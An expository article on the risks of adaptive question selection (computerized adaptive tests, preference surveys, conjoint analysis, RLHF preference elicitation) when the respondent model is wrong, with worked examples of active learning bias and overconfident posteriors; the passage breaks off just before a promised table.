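# Risks of adaptive query selection when the model of the human is wrong

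## How does an adaptive questioner work, and what does it assume?

In adaptive query selection, a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. It uses a respondent model, which is a formula for the probability of each answer to each question, given some unknown trait of the person answering. The trait might be the faintest light a person can see, skill at algebra, or dislike of losing money. The aim is usually to estimate the trait precisely with as few questions as possible.

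*Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) traces adaptive questioning to Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905, in which the examiner started near a child's expected level and chose easier or harder items based on the child's answers. The statistical version owes much to Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed rating an experiment by the information it should yield. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) notes that his approach was largely impractical to compute for decades. Adaptive questioning is now used in vision laboratories (the QUEST procedure is well known), computerized exams, surveys of economic preferences, and AI systems that learn what people want by asking them.

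### The loop

For example, *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated how strongly each of 2,000 American adults disliked losses, using ten questions per person. Each question offered a choice between a sure amount and a 50/50 lottery.

Their procedure begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of trait values that the researchers consider possible. They spread theirs evenly over a grid. For each question in stock, the computer works out how far an answer should narrow that distribution, and it puts the most promising question on the screen. The person answers. Bayes's rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the probability distribution over the trait after the answers so far:

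$$p_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\; p(y \mid \theta, x)}{\sum_{\theta'} p_{\text{old}}(\theta')\; p(y \mid \theta', x)}$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the answer, θ the trait, and *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) the respondent model. Each candidate value of θ gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the answer. The posterior then becomes the new prior, and the computer uses it to pick the next question. This repeats until a stopping rule is met.

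The stopping rule can be a fixed number of questions, as in that survey, or a required precision. For exams with a pass mark, *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* describes a test that ends once the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from the mark, which gives 95% confidence in the pass-or-fail decision. That confidence level, like every other measure of precision in the loop, is calculated from the respondent model.

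Simpler adaptive methods discard part of the range of possible values after each answer, so a single mistake, even on the first question, permanently rules out the person's true value. Chapman and colleagues' model allows for a mistake in every answer, so the true value always keeps some probability, and later answers can raise it again.

### Three respondent models

In perception experiments *x* is the strength of a stimulus, and the psychometric function gives the probability of a correct or positive response. Treutwein and Strasburger, in *Fitting the psychometric function*, write it with four parameters. With a logistic curve it reads

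$$\psi(x) = \gamma + (1-\gamma-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\theta)/\sigma}}$$

The threshold θ sets where on the stimulus scale the curve rises, and σ sets how gradually it rises (a small σ means a steep slope). The guess rate γ is the floor, the share of correct answers when the stimulus is too weak to perceive. The term λ lowers the ceiling to allow for lapses, trials on which the person answers without regard to the stimulus. For example, if an observer must report which of two intervals contained a flash, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.02, the observer is right 74% of the time at threshold and at most 98% of the time, however bright the flash. The lapse rate is 4%, since half of the random answers are correct by chance. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes a 2% lapse rate, which by the same arithmetic puts the ceiling at 99%.

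Exams use item response models, in which θ is the test-taker's ability and each question, or item, has parameters of its own. Antal, Erős and Imre (2010), in *Computerized adaptive testing*, give the three-parameter logistic model as

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-Da(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* its discrimination (how sharply it separates people just above and just below that difficulty), *c* the chance of guessing right, and *D* a scaling constant, typically 1.7. For an item with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, a test-taker of ability 0.5 has a 55% chance of success, and one of ability 1.5 has 86%. Setting *c* = 0 and *a* = 1 leaves the one-parameter model, in which only difficulty distinguishes one item from another. Many users of that model, often called the Rasch model, set *D* to 1 as well.

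The third model describes choices between two options. AI developers rely on it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a reward function *r*, a numerical score for outputs, to people's comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The rationality parameter β governs how reliably people pick the better option. If A scores one point higher than B, β = 1 implies that people choose A 73% of the time, and β = 5 implies 99%. At β = 0 they choose at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the usual practice amounts to setting β to 1, and that comparisons alone cannot reveal its value. This is because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities the same.

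*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) defends the formula as the description that assumes the least about someone who does well on average without always choosing best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the formula is convenient but argues for richer models, because people's limits have more structure than a single noise level can express.

The three formulas are the same S-shaped curve with different floors and ceilings. The RLHF survey also describes a variant in which people follow the choice formula 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random, which gives a psychometric function with a floor at 5% and a ceiling at 95%.

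### Choosing the next question

The most common rule for picking a question is to maximize expected information gain, the average reduction in posterior uncertainty that the model predicts from asking it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, write it as

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)}\big[\log p(y \mid \theta, x) - \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

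where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer averaged over everything θ might be. For questions with two possible answers the formula has a plain reading. Take the uncertainty of the answer as things stand, and subtract the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew θ. A question scores well when its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the trait. A question whose answer is a coin toss for everybody scores zero.

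For example, suppose a test-taker's ability is −2, 0 or 2, with the prior in the table below, and the exam can use items of difficulty 0 (type A) or 1 (type B). The respondent model is the one-parameter model with *D* = 1.

| Ability | Prior | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Posterior after solving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
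| 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Averaged over the prior, the chance of a correct answer to A is 0.50, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the examiner knew the ability, 0.763 bits would remain on average. The expected gain from A is the difference, 0.237 bits. The same calculation for B gives 0.215 bits, so the examiner asks A.

If the answer is correct, Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching chance of solving A (0.25 × 0.12, 0.50 × 0.50, 0.25 × 0.88) and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the last column. With that column as the new prior, another A item would bring 0.175 bits and a B item 0.189, so the exam moves to B, the harder type. After a wrong answer, it would have stayed with A, because another A item would bring 0.175 bits and a B item only 0.128.

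Many adaptive exams use an older criterion, Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers change as the trait changes. For an item that people get right or wrong, Antal and colleagues give it as

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(\theta)\,(1-P(\theta))}$$

where *P*′ is the slope of the response curve. In the one-parameter model with *D* = 1 this reduces to *P*(1 − *P*), which peaks at 0.25 when the test-taker has an even chance of success. That is why adaptive exams home in on questions that people get right about half the time. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 requires a total of about 11, or at least 45 items even with perfect aim.

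Fisher information depends on the true θ, which the exam is meant to estimate. In practice the exam uses its current estimate instead, which may be far off early in the test. Rainforth and colleagues prefer expected information gain because it averages over all the values of θ that remain plausible. Both criteria assume that the response curve is correct.

### What adaptive questioning saves

The attraction of adaptive questioning is that it needs fewer questions. Chapman and colleagues took the answers that 120 students had given to the same 140 choices and used their procedure to reorder the questions for each student. Twenty adaptively ordered questions gave about as much information as 50 in random order. They measured this against the model's own estimate from all 140 answers, so the comparison assumes the model is correct. They also simulated 10,000 people who answered exactly as the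 model prescribes. After 20 questions, the procedure's estimates of risk and loss aversion were off by 15% on average, compared with 35% or more for two standard survey methods.

Exams show savings of a similar size. Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, summarize half a century of studies as showing that adaptive testing cuts test length by at least half with no loss of precision. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, asked real people to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and reached a test–retest reliability of 0.95 or higher within 10 to 20 questions. This is evidence that the results are repeatable, but not that they are accurate, because a procedure that made the same error both times would score just as well.

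A psychiatric example in Weiss's paper is more persuasive because it checks the scores against an independent diagnosis. An adaptive version of a 161-item mood scale needed 27 items on average, and its scores separated patients with and without a diagnosis of bipolar disorder by 1.19 standard deviations. The separation was 0.63 for the full scale, scored conventionally.

### When no setting of the model fits

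A respondent model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how the person answers. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives two causes, deliberate simplification and missing knowledge. Both apply to the exam by Antal and colleagues, who gave every item the same discrimination because even a tutor finds that quantity hard to judge.

Enough answers will outweigh a prior that favours the wrong values, as long as it gives the right value some probability. In Chapman and colleagues' reordering exercise, the procedure chose questions almost as well with a flat prior as with one tuned to the students' actual traits. Misspecification is a different problem because when the model itself is wrong, none of the values it allows is right, so more answers cannot correct the error.

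There is still a least bad one. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, define the best-fitting parameter as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g,\; y\sim f(x)}\big[\mathcal{L}(m(x,\theta),\, y)\big]$$

Here *f* is the person's true behaviour, *m* is the model, and 𝓛 is the loss, a penalty for poor predictions. The target distribution, *g*, is how often each kind of question arises in the situations where the result will be used. It need not resemble the design distribution, which is how often the procedure asks each kind of question.

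The choice of distribution matters because a wrong model has a different best fit for each one. Suppose a person is careless when two options are close and careful when they are far apart. She chooses as if β were 1 when the rewards differ by 1, and as if β were 2 when they differ by 2, so no single β describes her. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the best-fitting β is about 1.4 if the two kinds of choice are equally common, and about 1.1 if nine choices in ten are close ones. If she had the same β for every choice, both mixtures would give the same best fit.

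### How people depart from the formulas

Lapses, such as a blink, a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention, are the most obvious departure from the model. They are a particular concern with children, and *Psychophysics with children* simulates what happens to threshold estimates as the share of random answers rises. Guessing also varies more than a constant guessing parameter (γ or *c*) implies. Treutwein and Strasburger concede that several experimenters have disproved the assumption that guessing is independent of the stimulus. Some people also favour one of the alternatives when they guess.

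A model can include parameters for lapses and guesses, but most adaptive procedures estimate only one or two parameters and fix the rest at conventional values, such as a lapse rate of zero. Treutwein and Strasburger compare fixing a parameter to giving it an infinitely sharp prior, which treats its value as known exactly even though nobody has measured it.

Chapman and colleagues' model also leaves out the tendency to overweight small probabilities, and it assumes that people's sensitivity to money curves the same way for gains and losses. They had reasons for both choices, and they report similar results when they refit the answers with more flexible formulas. This is reassuring about the formulas they tried, but the refits reuse answers to questions that the simpler model picked.

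The loop also treats θ as fixed from the first question to the last, but people's preferences change. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* used an adaptive procedure to test the same people after fasting and in a control session. Hunger made them less willing to wait, even for money and music. Fatigue affects people within a single session. Adaptive methods have an advantage here, since Weiss and Şahin expect shorter tests to tire people less.

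An adaptive questioner also implicitly assumes that an answer depends only on the trait and the current question. Order effects violate this assumption. An ordinary offer may look stingy after a run of generous ones, for example. Layout also affects answers. In the price lists that Chapman and colleagues used for comparison, people switched from one option to the other unusually often at the first and last rows.

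Finally, some people answer strategically. A survey participant who realizes that answers shape later offers could pretend to like lotteries so that the procedure offers larger sure amounts. Chapman and colleagues accept that adaptive designs generally cannot guarantee that answering honestly is in a participant's interest, but they consider the problem minor in practice. Their participants had little to gain from answering strategically and would have had to work out how the procedure chose its questions. An applicant taking a high-stakes exam has stronger reasons to answer strategically.

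### One model, two uses

Any statistical analysis suffers when its model is wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that adaptive questioning is more exposed because such methods "rely on the specified model twice", first to select the data and then to draw inferences from them. In the formulas above, *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) appears in both Bayes's rule and the expected information gain. One known consequence is active learning bias, the extra error from learning on unrepresentative questions. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) argues that protection has to cover data gathering and inference together, because errors in the two interact.

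The exam from the worked example shows both errors in a single step. Suppose its items are multiple-choice with four options, so that anyone can guess right a quarter of the time, but the one-parameter model doesn't account for guessing. A weak test-taker, with ability −2, guesses the first item correctly. The exam misinterprets the answer and cuts the probability of that ability from 0.25 to 0.06, where a model with the right guess rate would have cut it only to 0.14. This error also affects the next question. The exam moves to the harder type of item, while the model with the right guess rate would have asked another item of difficulty 0, because its expected information is 0.132 bits, against 0.113 for the harder item. On the harder item, this test-taker's best chance of a correct answer is to guess again.

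## Why does a wrong model do more harm when it also chooses the questions?

If the model in the multiple-choice exam above had used the right guess rate, a Bayesian examiner could have ignored how the questions were chosen.

### When the choice of questions drops out

If the trait has the value θ, the probability of everything that happens in a session of *T* questions is

$$p(\text{record} \mid \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid h_{t-1})\; p(y_t \mid \theta, x_t)$$

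where *h* is the history of questions and answers up to that point. The factor *p*(*x* | *h*) is the probability that the computer picks a particular question. The computer knows nothing about θ beyond the history, so this factor is the same for every candidate value of θ and cancels when Bayes's rule compares them. The posterior is the same as if somebody had fixed the same list of questions in advance and got the same answers.

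This is an application of the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data contain about a parameter is in the likelihood function, the probability of the observed data at each value of the parameter. The selection rule cancels out however poor it is, even if it comes from a wrong model.

The argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the selection and uses a correct respondent model, *p*(*y* | θ, *x*). If an exam uses a warm-up quiz to pick its items and then discards the quiz, the remaining record no longer shows why those items were picked, and the factor doesn't cancel.

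### The dispute over adaptive surveys

Marketing researchers argued about this in the 2000s in the context of conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much each feature adds to a product's appeal (the feature's partworth). Respondents see pairs of hypothetical products and rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. A widely used program, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, uses the respondent's earlier answers to pick pairs that look nearly equal in appeal.

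*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) simulated 1,000 identical respondents who each rated 20 such pairs of laptop bags. The true partworths of ten features, including price, ran from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and the random noise in the answers favoured neither side. The estimates were still too high, by 18% for the two smallest partworths and by 11–13% for the rest. Price was one of the two most inflated, so the estimated dollar values of the other features were too low. A feature worth $150 to buyers appeared to be worth $142, so a manufacturer who could add it for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

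The cause resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose a respondent compares a handle with a logo, and the program then asks directly about whichever seemed less valuable. It estimates the value of the other feature by adding the gap from the first answer. But the other feature came out ahead partly by luck, so on average the gap is too large and the estimate too high. Over many surveys, both features are overestimated by the same average amount, which is a larger share of the less valuable feature's true value.

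Hauser and Toubia checked this explanation by keeping the adaptively chosen questions and generating fresh answers to them. The average bias fell from 4.2 to 0.2, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The questions therefore caused no detectable bias once they no longer depended on the noise in the answers. Other adaptive rules may avoid the problem too. One rule, which asks about the direction of greatest remaining uncertainty, had a bias of at most 1%.

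Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) and in a 2008 paper for a conference run by Sawtooth Software, which makes the program. They agreed that the bias exists and reproduced it with only three questions per respondent. The true partworths were 1 and 2, and the estimates averaged 1.20 and 2.41. But they objected that bias describes how an estimate would behave over many imaginary repetitions of a survey, while a company has one set of answers and wants to know which partworths those answers make probable. The posterior gives those probabilities, and the selection rule does not affect it.

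The two findings are compatible. A posterior can be right on average over people drawn from the prior and still err in a consistent direction for a person with particular tastes. More importantly, the simulated respondents in both cases behaved as the regression model assumes, adding up the features and some normally distributed noise, so the simulations could not show what happens when the model is wrong.

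Hauser and Toubia used field data to compare 88 people who answered a fixed set of questions about laptop bags with 80 who answered adaptive ones. The partworths were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group, and the estimated value of a handle was $28 instead of $16. The simulations had suggested a bias of only 12–18%. The groups were small and may have differed in their tastes, so Hauser and Toubia treat the comparison as only suggestive.

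One possible reason for the larger gap is that people rate closely matched pairs differently. Earlier researchers had proposed that respondents who see only such pairs stretch their ratings to use the whole scale. That would inflate the partworths, and the likelihood principle would not prevent it, because the regression has no term for stretching. Hauser and Toubia also estimated that answers to the adaptive questions were 16% noisier. This figure is less reliable because they left out the initial ratings that had influenced which questions were selected. Liu, Otter and Allenby warn about this kind of omission.

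### Where the protection ends

When the respondent model is wrong, the selection rule still cancels from Bayes's rule, but as answers accumulate, the posterior generally settles on the parameter that fits best on the questions asked, while the user wants the one that fits best on the target distribution. David MacKay, whose *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) helped to establish the approach, wrote that its dependence on a correct set of hypotheses "may prove to be" its main weakness.

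A test-taker who guesses shows how much the questions matter. Suppose that she gets 25% of the items she can't solve right by guessing, while the tester uses the one-parameter model (with *D* = 1), which has no guessing. If every item has the same difficulty, the tester's estimate is the ability at which the model's success rate equals her actual one. Writing *d* for the items' difficulty minus her true ability, the estimate is too high by

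$$\text{error} = \ln\frac{4 + e^{d}}{3}$$

The unit is the logit. In this model, one extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

| Item difficulty minus true ability | Actual success rate | Error in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 91% | +0.32 |
| 0 | 62.5% | +0.51 |
| 0.69 | 50% | +0.69 |
| 2 | 34% | +1.33 |

The error grows with difficulty because on hard items a larger share of her correct answers are guesses. A fixed test with every item at her true ability is off by 0.51, however long it is.

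Now suppose the tester adapts by always setting the difficulty equal to his current estimate, which is the most informative choice under the assumed model. He begins at her true ability, asks a long batch of items, and re-estimates her ability from that batch. The estimate is 0.51 logits too high, so the next batch is harder by 0.51. She guesses more of those items, and the estimate rises to 0.64 above the truth. A third batch brings it to 0.67. The estimate stops changing only when she answers half the items correctly, which is the rate the model predicts when difficulty equals ability. This happens when the items are ln 2, or about 0.69, logits above her true ability. A tester who updates after every answer and uses all the answers ends up with the same error.

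Adaptive selection increases the error from 0.51 to 0.69 because each overestimate leads to harder items, on which guessing distorts the estimate more. On true-or-false items, guessing succeeds half the time, so the test-taker's success rate stays above 50% at any difficulty and the estimate keeps climbing for as long as the test continues. A fixed test set at her true ability would be off by only 1.10.

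Adaptive selection doesn't always add this much error. If the test-taker never guesses but carelessly fails a tenth of the items she could solve, the fixed test underestimates her ability by 0.20 and the adaptive one by 0.22. The table also shows that a fixed test whose items are much too hard can do worse than an adaptive one.

### Fitting a line to a curve

In the guessing example, the error passes from the answers to the choice of questions and back. Sloman and colleagues studied a simpler case without this loop, where the choice of questions can still do harm. They fitted polynomials to noisy data by Bayesian linear regression, with a fixed noise level. A new observation at *x* then reduces the uncertainty about the coefficients by an amount that depends on *x* and the assumed noise, but not on the value observed. The answers therefore don't affect which questions are chosen, and the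 researcher could list all the questions before starting.

If the model is a straight line, the most informative observation is always at one end of the range, because observations there do most to pin down the line. This is sensible if the truth is a line, but the procedure never observes the middle, where it could detect a curve. Suppose the truth is *y* = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1, and every *x* in that range matters equally. The best-fitting line is *y* = *x* − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. Observations at the two ends give *y* = *x* instead, with a mean squared error of 0.033, six times as large. More observations at the ends only confirm the same line. Observations at 0.21 and 0.79 would have given the best-fitting line, because the curve crosses it there.

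In their main simulations, Sloman and colleagues fitted a line, a quadratic and a cubic to data from a quadratic curve with noise of standard deviation 100. The target distribution was uniform from 0 to 100, and each of the 1,000 simulated experiments used 100 observations. They scored each fit by the negative log likelihood of new observations, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to what actually happens. For the quadratic and the cubic, which can both reproduce the true curve, adaptive selection reduced this penalty faster than random selection, and the two selection methods ended at the best achievable level. For the line, which cannot reproduce the curve, adaptive selection ended with a higher penalty than random selection.

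To see whether a worse model suffers more, they measured the degree of misspecification as

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\big[D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,m(x,\theta^*)\big)\big]$$

where *f*, *m*, *g* and θ\* are the truth, the model, the target distribution and the best-fitting parameter, as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is the average extra log penalty from predicting with the model instead of the truth. They measured active learning bias as

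$$\text{ALB} = \frac{\text{expected penalty after adaptive selection}}{\text{expected penalty at } \theta^*} - 1$$

so a value of 0.1 means a penalty 10% above that of the best-fitting parameter. The bias grew with the degree of misspecification, both for lines fitted to quadratics and for quadratics fitted to cubics.

A given set of unrepresentative questions does more damage when the model is further from the truth. Sloman and colleagues had expected the damage to grow with the model's error, but because they thought a more mistaken model would be worse at choosing questions. That can't explain the result here, because the design was the same however wrong the model was. They saw the same pattern when they restricted the range of questions in other ways, without active learning.

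### Assuming more noise

They also raised the model's assumed noise from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000, and active learning bias disappeared in both polynomial set-ups. A larger assumed noise slightly changes which questions are chosen, so they repeated the simulations with the questions that the original noise level would have produced. The improvement was almost identical, which means it came from the model's predictions and not from better questions.

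Assuming more noise can lower the log penalty without bringing the line any closer to the curve. A squared prediction error *E* adds *E*/(2σ²) to the penalty, where σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise. If σ is ten times larger, the same misplaced line adds only a hundredth as much, because the model's predictions are vaguer. Sloman and colleagues recommend assuming more noise as a precaution, but note that it weakens the conclusions one can draw from a limited number of answers.

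When the observations were yes-or-no answers, assuming more noise reduced the bias but never eliminated it. A logistic curve based on a straight line was fitted to data from one based on a quadratic, and adaptive selection did worse than random selection at all three assumed noise levels.

### The 200 gambles

Sloman and colleagues' last experiment is closer to the surveys of economic preferences described earlier, although its participants were simulated. The researchers generated 200 gambles at random. Each offered a gain *G* with probability *p* and a loss *L* otherwise, and a participant could either accept it or decline it and neither gain nor lose anything. The target distribution gave all 200 gambles equal weight.

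The respondent model was a simple version of expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. It values a gamble at

$$V = p\,G^{\alpha} - (1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the size of the loss and α, the only unknown, sets how quickly people's sensitivity to larger amounts tapers off. The prior spread α evenly between 0 and 1. The simulated people instead followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better:

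$$V = w(p)\,G^{\alpha} - w(1-p)\,\Lambda L^{\alpha}, \qquad w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

The loss-aversion factor Λ, between 1 and 2, makes losses weigh more than gains. The function *w* distorts the probabilities, overweighting small ones. The probability of accepting is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−εV</sup>) under both theories, with ε = 1.

The expected utility model gives a gamble with equal chances of winning or losing $10 a value of zero for every α, so it predicts that everyone accepts the gamble half the time. A prospect-theory chooser with α = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and Λ = 1.5 accepts it only a third of the time. Asking her about this gamble would quickly reveal her loss aversion, but an adaptive procedure would have no reason to ask. The expected information gain is zero because the model predicts the same 50% chance of acceptance whatever α is. The expected gain is small for gambles with nearly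 equal odds and stakes for the same reason.

Each of the 1,000 simulations had 100 questions, and predictions were scored on all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random selection both reached the best fit, but adaptive selection reached it sooner. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive selection ended with systematically worse predictions than random selection. The bias again tended to grow with the degree of misspecification, though less regularly than in the polynomial simulations. Assuming noisier choices (ε = 0.1 instead of 1) reduced the bias.

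These results show that the harm from a wrong model can outweigh the benefit of asking informative questions, even for a familiar pair of theories. They don't show how often this happens with real people and a better model. Chapman and colleagues' model, for example, included loss aversion, so it was probably less wrong than this one.

### When errors add up and when they cancel

Tang and colleagues give a formula that accounts for both the harmful and the harmless cases. Let *f*\*(*x*) be the true average answer to question *x*, *f̄*(*x*) the prediction of the best-fitting model, and *f̂*(*x*) the prediction of the model as estimated from the answers. The mean squared error over the target distribution is then

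$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big]}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The misspecification term is the error of the best-fitting model, which no choice of questions can change. The estimation term measures how far the estimate based on the answers is from that best fit. If the model is correct, the misspecification and interaction terms are both zero. The interaction term is positive when the estimate tends to miss the best fit in the same direction as the best fit misses the truth, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification. It is negative when the two tend to miss in opposite directions, which they call de-amplification.

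The table applies the formula to the line fitted to *y* = *x*² and to the test-taker who guesses. For her, suppose that half the items in the target distribution are one logit easier than her true ability and half are two logits harder. The errors in her case are in the model's estimate of her chance of success.

| Example | Misspecification | Estimation | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
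| Line through the ends of *y* = *x*² | 0.0056 | 0.0278 | 0 | 0.0333 |
| Adaptive test, guesser | 0.0055 | 0.0047 | −0.0011 | 0.0091 |

On this target distribution, the best-fitting ability is 1.13 above her true ability, and the adaptive test settles at 0.69. The best fit overestimates her success on the easier items, predicting 89% when her actual rate is 80%. The adaptive estimate is lower and predicts 84%, so the two errors partly cancel. On the harder items they reinforce each other, because the best fit predicts 30% and the adaptive estimate 21%, while she succeeds 34% of the time. Overall, the cancellation slightly outweighs the reinforcement and offsets about a quarter of the estimation term.

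On the same target distribution, which test is better depends on whether the examiner wants to know her ability or predict her score on these items. The fixed test at her true ability estimates that ability more closely, with an error of 0.51, but it predicts her answers less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0123 compared with 0.0091 for the adaptive test.

In linear regression the interaction term is always zero, for a geometric reason. We can treat every possible set of predictions as a point in space, where distance is the root mean squared error over the target distribution. The predictions that a linear model can make form a flat surface, and the best fit is the point on it nearest the truth. The line from the truth to that point meets the surface at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, a linear model's squared error is therefore the squared distance from the truth to the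 best fit plus the squared distance from the best fit to the model's predictions.

Most respondent models, including the three S-shaped curves in the previous section, give a curved surface instead. If the surface bends around the truth, moving away from the best fit adds less error than Pythagoras's theorem implies, and the interaction term is negative. In the extreme case of a circle with the truth at its centre, every parameter value is equally wrong, so the interaction term cancels the estimation term and no choice of questions can make the predictions worse. If the surface bends away from the truth, the interaction term is positive and a poor choice of questions does more harm.

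If the predictions come from a single parameter value, cancellation can't bring the total below the misspecification term, because no single value predicts better than the best fit. A wrong model can also be fairly harmless without any cancellation, if the misspecification is slight for the questions that matter or if the chosen questions happen to have nearly the same best fit as the target distribution, like the observations at 0.21 and 0.79 above.

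Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error, which shows how unrepresentative questions can magnify misspecification. With a very large number of answers and no interaction, the limit is

$$\max_x \frac{g(x)}{q(x)} \;\times\; \max_x \big(\bar f(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2$$

where *q* is the design distribution. If one kind of question makes up 20% of the target distribution but only 2% of the questions asked, the first factor is at least 10. The limit requires that every kind of question has some chance of being asked, since otherwise that factor is infinite. Actual errors may be well below the limit, and Tang and colleagues leave open how close they come to it.

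Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative questions are only part of the problem. In one, a simulated sensor had to locate two sound sources from 30 loudness readings, using a model in which the sources were two and a half times as strong as they really were. Under standard adaptive selection, the prediction error rose slightly as readings accumulated, even though the readings were becoming more representative of the target distribution. The researchers suspect that the selected readings amplified the model's error. A query rule they designed to favour cancellation of that error chose the least representative readings of all the methods they compared, but led to the most accurate predictions.

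## Why does the procedure grow confident in a wrong answer?

The width of a posterior depends on how informative the answers are under the model, not on how well the model fits them. In some common models, the width doesn't depend on the answers at all.

### A line that fits at one point

Take the curve *y* = *x*² between 0 and 1 again, but this time fit a line through the origin, *y* = *bx*, so that the slope *b* is the only unknown. The noise in the answers is normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. With a flat prior, the posterior after *n* observations is a normal distribution with

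$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum x_i^2}$$

As with the earlier straight line, the variance doesn't depend on any observed *y*. If the current variance is *v*, the expected information gain from an observation at *x* is ½ log(1 + *x*²*v*/σ²). This is greatest at *x* = 1, so the procedure always observes there. The true value at that point is 1, so the estimated slope tends to 1. Observations spread evenly over the range would lead to a slope of 0.75, the best fit if every *x* matters equally.

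| | Always at *x* = 1 | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the long run | 1 | 0.75 |
| Mean squared error over the range | 1/30 | 1/80 |
| Reported variance | σ²/*n* | 3σ²/*n* |

The adaptive procedure's error is 2.7 times as large, yet its reported variance is a third as large. With σ = 0.1 and 100 observations, its reported 95% interval is about 0.98 to 1.02, and the best-fitting slope is 25 reported standard errors from the estimate. After 400 observations it is 50 standard errors away, because the gap stays at 0.25 while the reported standard error halves. In the multiple-choice exam, the 0.69-logit error is also large relative to the reported uncertainty, at about 3.5 reported standard errors after 100 items.

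Coverage is how often a reported interval, such as a 95% interval, contains the true value. Coverage here is practically zero if the true value means the best-fitting slope for the whole range, but 95% if it means the slope that fits best at *x* = 1.

Estimating the noise from the data would not reveal the problem, because the answers at *x* = 1 scatter around the fitted line as the model predicts. At *x* = 0.5 the answers would average 0.25 rather than the 0.5 the line predicts, but the procedure never queries that point.

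Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove a starker version with two possible experiments. Under the model, the first has an unknown average θ and the second has an average of zero. The second experiment therefore has an expected information gain of zero, like the even-odds $10 gamble, so a procedure that seeks information about θ never runs it and never finds out if its average is not really zero. In another of their examples, two experiments each fit the model alone and contradict it only in combination. The same can happen with the line through the origin. Observations at *x* = 0.5 alone would fit a slope of 0.5 perfectly, so it takes observations at two or more positions to show the curve.

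### When more information does harm

Statisticians usually assume that a more informative experiment is never worse on average. David Blackwell made this precise in the early 1950s. One experiment is more informative than a second if someone who doesn't know the truth could reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) explains that a person who updates correctly and acts optimally never expects to do worse with the more informative experiment, whatever the decision. If the extra information hurt, she could add the noise herself. This property is called Blackwell monotonicity.

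The argument fails when the model is wrong, because the person doesn't know that she would be better off with less information. For example, suppose a shopper prefers one of two products, and a questioner starts with even odds on which one. The questioner's model assumes that shoppers name the product they prefer 90% of the time, but the real figure is 60%. Answers to repeated questions are independent. The table shows the average log penalty, in bits, for the probability that the questioner finally assigns to the shopper's real preference.

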